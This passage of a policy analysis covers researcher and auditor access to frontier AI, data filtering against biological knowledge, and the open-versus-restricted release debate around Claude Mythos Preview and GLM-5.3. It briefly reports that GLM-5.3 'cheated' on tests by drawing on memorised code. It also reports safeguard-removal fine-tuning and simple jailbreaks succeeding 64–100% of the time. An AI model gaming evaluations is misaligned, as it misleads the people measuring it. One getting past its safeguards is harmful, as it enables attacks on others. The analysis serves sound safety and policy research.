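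In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published a more detailed account of the security problem, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The report drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. It found that nobody had mapped the risks of evaluator access well. Developers therefore restrict access out of caution, and evaluators lack the information they need.

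Their remedy is a grid that compares six types of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure, against seven risks. These risks include theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that persists when it should have ended. Each cell has a severity rating, and the framework assigns the safeguards to the developer, the evaluator or both. The grid can help a company see which precaution would make a given kind of access acceptable.

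The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders can demand, supported the project. The framework covers only closed models and leaves out evaluations by government regulators.

### Access programmes and hired auditors

Most academics apply to an access programme and never reach the point of negotiating over a model's internals. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public terms of ten such programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026, six of them run by leading AI companies. Eight give out credits or user accounts. These lower the price of access, an obstacle for some of the researchers interviewed in 2023, but do not in themselves let anyone see more of a model's internals.

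Lavinda had expected to find hidden requirements that a researcher's university would have to meet, but found only three. Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about whether recipients used it or what came of it. The terms of eight or nine programmes, depending on who counted, did not make clear that a recipient could start the intended work without further approval from a university.

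That last figure is the least reliable, because it includes unclear cases and the two rounds of AI-assisted coding often disagreed about which programmes belonged in it. Lavinda also describes one award first-hand, as the researcher who won it. It provided 25 accounts, but the university required a review even of free AI tools, and eighteen days after the request the only response was an automatic ticket. One case cannot show how common such delays are, but it shows why the number of accounts a company gives away is a poor measure of how much research it makes possible.

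Auditors may soon have a more formal role in the United States. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

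None of the dated commitments covers how much of a model auditors may see, so each company apparently settles this with the firm it hires. The right amount of access depends on what the auditor is checking. The companies have said that their controls should stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. To check this, an auditor would probably need records of how models behave inside the company and a chance to test the controls, but might need the weights less than someone measuring dangerous capabilities would.

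The September accord behind these pledges also leaves the choice of auditor open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and so stands to gain from stricter rules. A company could agree a narrow scope with a firm that had helped design its controls, and customers might take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

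## Open weights against restricted access, 2023 to 2026

An auditor can delay a release or ask for fixes only while the developer has the sole copy of the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, any remaining protection has to be built into them.

### Protection inside the file

The usual protection is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

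A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They listed terms typical of research that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of those terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

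To see what the models had learned, the team used a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to weapons. A model can score 46% on this test by always picking the longest answer, while random guessing would score 25%. So the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and wrote a second version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

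The team then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for all 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid the best of those safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

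O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand steps is still not much, because anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle for an attacker is finding good training data, and the dataset for their own test cost more than $200,000 to make. A filtered model can also use dangerous information given to it, and no combination of safeguards withstood every attack. The models were small, had no training as chatbots and answered only factual questions, so the results may not carry over to a leading model that can plan and use tools.

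Filtering training data seems to remove facts but not dispositions. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, probably because being rude takes no special knowledge. Hacking may be an even harder case. Z.ai, a Chinese company, published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the improvement over the previous version to training done after the base model was finished. The new version more than doubled the old one's scores at exploiting software flaws, and filtering the original training data would not have prevented that gain. It is also hard to see how a developer could remove the knowledge needed for hacking from a model meant to write software.

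### The case for publishing anyway

Supporters of open weights mostly accept that people can remove the safeguards. They dispute how much harm follows. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They set out six steps for estimating it:

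1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Phishing shows why the second and third steps matter. A language model can write a convincing email, but criminals could already do that, and much of the defence consists of spam filters and browser warnings, which act after the email is written. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps. Their own analysis found little marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, and considerably more from fake intimate images of real people.

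The framework is a good correction to studies that show a model giving a dangerous answer without checking whether the same answer is in a library. Its weakness is that the baseline moves with each release. If every developer compares a new model with the last one published, each release can look harmless while the total danger grows a lot. The 2024 finding about software flaws is also out of date because it concerned models that could do very little hacking by themselves.

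Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had taken a more cautious view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had been good for most software and most AI models so far, but thought some models would soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. For those, they wanted developers to pursue the benefits of openness by other means, such as staged release and privileged access for researchers and auditors. They also doubted that publishing such models would bring the usual advantage of open software, that many people find and fix its faults, because a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it and malicious users will not.

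One common reply is that some other developer will publish a similar model soon, so restraint achieves nothing. That prediction has held up well. AISI found that on cyber tasks, the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. But AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix vulnerabilities before everyone else gets the same ability. The argument is also weaker for the few companies leading open release than for those behind them, because the leaders' decisions determine how long the lag is.

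Defenders benefit from open weights too, and sometimes have no substitute. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American frontier models got in the way. Seger and colleagues would presumably answer that a company like Hugging Face should have privileged access to a closed model. That answer works only if access is arranged before the emergency, and here it evidently wasn't. AISI also uses open weights for some of its safety research.

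Open models give ordinary users the same privacy and independence from the provider that activists value. The risk of losing access became much more concrete in June 2026, when an export restriction effectively banned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026) that the AI world was still "reeling" from the restriction when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Open models are also cheaper, which benefits criminals as much as legitimate users. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Claude Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

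Few people have the hardware to run the largest models. GLM-5.3, for example, needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Someone who rents a server instead has to trust its owner, although they can move the same model to someone else's server. The privacy argument is therefore strongest for smaller models, which people also fear least.

### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

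In 2026 two companies took opposite approaches to AI models with similar abilities. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to Project Glasswing, a programme that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as limited to a few major technology companies. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic explain the decision in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. They were most worried that Mythos Preview could both turn software flaws into the building blocks of an exploit (a working method of attacking a flaw) and combine those blocks into a complete attack. AISI also found the model a step up from its predecessors.

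This was structured access in Shevlane's sense, with unusually strict control over who could use the model. Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to another Anthropic publication, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It withheld the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while letting selected security partners use the model under controlled conditions. Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks, but said the ability had developed faster than it expected. The company argued that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield", and that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have the same tools as large firms. It acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after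 release. Z.ai published the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

Several organisations then tested the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. Irregular, a security research firm, released its results a month later, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes them. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives the figures for Anthropic's comparison of exploits.

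| Tester | What it measured | Result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Claude Fable 5 |
| Z.ai | Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4, compared with 78.0 for Fable 5 |
| CAISI | Cyber ability | The most capable open-weight model |
| Anthropic | Building exploits, in 410 attempts | 50 successes, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview |
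| Anthropic | Getting past the safeguards by simple means | Worked 64% to 100% of the time |
| Irregular | 13 simulated attacks with many stages | Completed 3 at least once and refused none |

The near-tie Anthropic reported is the most alarming of these results, but Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai. Its warning about Mythos Preview had also been good publicity. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* pointed out that a company with the best model has little to lose by generating publicity while it prepares a commercial launch. On the other side, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, also has a commercial interest, because he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips they need.

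The independent tests support part of Anthropic's account. CAISI's July assessment had judged GLM-5.2 about equal at cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, so a successor with twice GLM-5.2's exploit scores would be a serious tool. Irregular called GLM-5.3's result the strongest it had recorded for an open-weight model. But GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). AISI had likewise found GLM-5.2 further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. GLM-5.3 was therefore probably close to Mythos Preview at turning a flaw into an exploit, but weaker at carrying an attack through a whole network.

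Irregular also found that in about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs it examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, which sometimes gave it an early clue. A high score on old software may therefore overstate what a model can find in new software. Closed models also draw on remembered code, so this doesn't put GLM-5.3 at a particular disadvantage.

There is little disagreement about safeguards. Irregular tested the officially released version and met no refusals. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai had told reporters about systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, but critics replied that these become harder to enforce after release. Anthropic's simple attacks failed against its own safeguarded models. Shevlane's argument about use controls would predict this contrast.

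Lambert replied to Anthropic on 6 October that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and that this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is reasonable evidence against the most frightening predictions but weaker evidence of safety, as with GPT-2, because neither Z.ai nor the victims can easily tell which model an attacker used. On the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

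Lambert soon reopened the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), published on 30 October. He described a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people were calling "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working", with more people and money going into repairs. A surge in disclosures can reflect successful defence as well as growing risk, because defenders report the flaws they find. The count also doesn't separate the effect of GLM-5.3 from that of closed models.

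Anthropic's delay gave large software companies nearly five months to look for flaws before a comparable tool was free to download. On an updated machine, GLM-5.3 cannot exploit the flaws they found and fixed in that time. However, the figure of 10,000 refers to flaws discovered, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. Disclosure can even increase the risk for people who are slow to update, since Mythos Preview could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

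It is also unclear how many of the discoveries needed Mythos Preview. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, judged the jump in exploit development to be real and large, about seven months ahead of the trend. They were unsure about progress in finding flaws, because spending on the search had surged at the same time. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

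Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without catastrophe. This is evidence against the need for restrictions as strict as Glasswing's, but it does little to support open weights, because GPT-5.5 was a closed model that OpenAI could monitor. An ordinary API with good monitoring might have prevented much of the harm while giving access to the small teams that Glasswing excluded.

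Z.ai's own two-week delay probably achieved much less. Its partners had time to find some flaws, but the safeguards it was strengthening failed in Anthropic's tests. Two weeks is also very little time to repair software that thousands of organisations use.

### American and Chinese policy

American policy on open weights has changed direction more than once. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Such tasks included helping novices make biological weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks. The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards, so it took account of the fact that users can remove safeguards from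 published weights. The order did not restrict the release of weights, but it told the Commerce Department to study the matter.

The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) answered in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report adopted the idea of marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that point or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act if a model crossed them. The advice was sensible but depended on the government building the capacity to notice in time that a model had crossed a threshold.

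President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July, *America's AI Action Plan* moved federal policy from tolerating open models to promoting them. It presented them as useful to start-ups, universities and organisations with sensitive data, and as a way to make American technology the world's standard. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

Chinese models then strained that policy. In July 2026 Washington was again discussing limits on open weights, which Microsoft and other companies opposed in their industry letter. In mid-August Axios reported that the administration still appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. At the start of December there was still no general federal ban on publishing weights. The dated pledges that six American companies had made to the White House covered auditors and internal controls.

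China's government has promoted open-source AI at home and in its diplomacy, including in the Global AI Governance Action Plan it published in July 2025. The government's safety framework of September 2025 warns that open models can pass on their defects and make misuse easier.

An American ban on open weights would restrict American developers but leave the Chinese lab Z.ai free to publish. Chip restrictions and blocks on distillation may slow Chinese labs, but neither affects models that have already been released. Hugging Face's page for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in one month.
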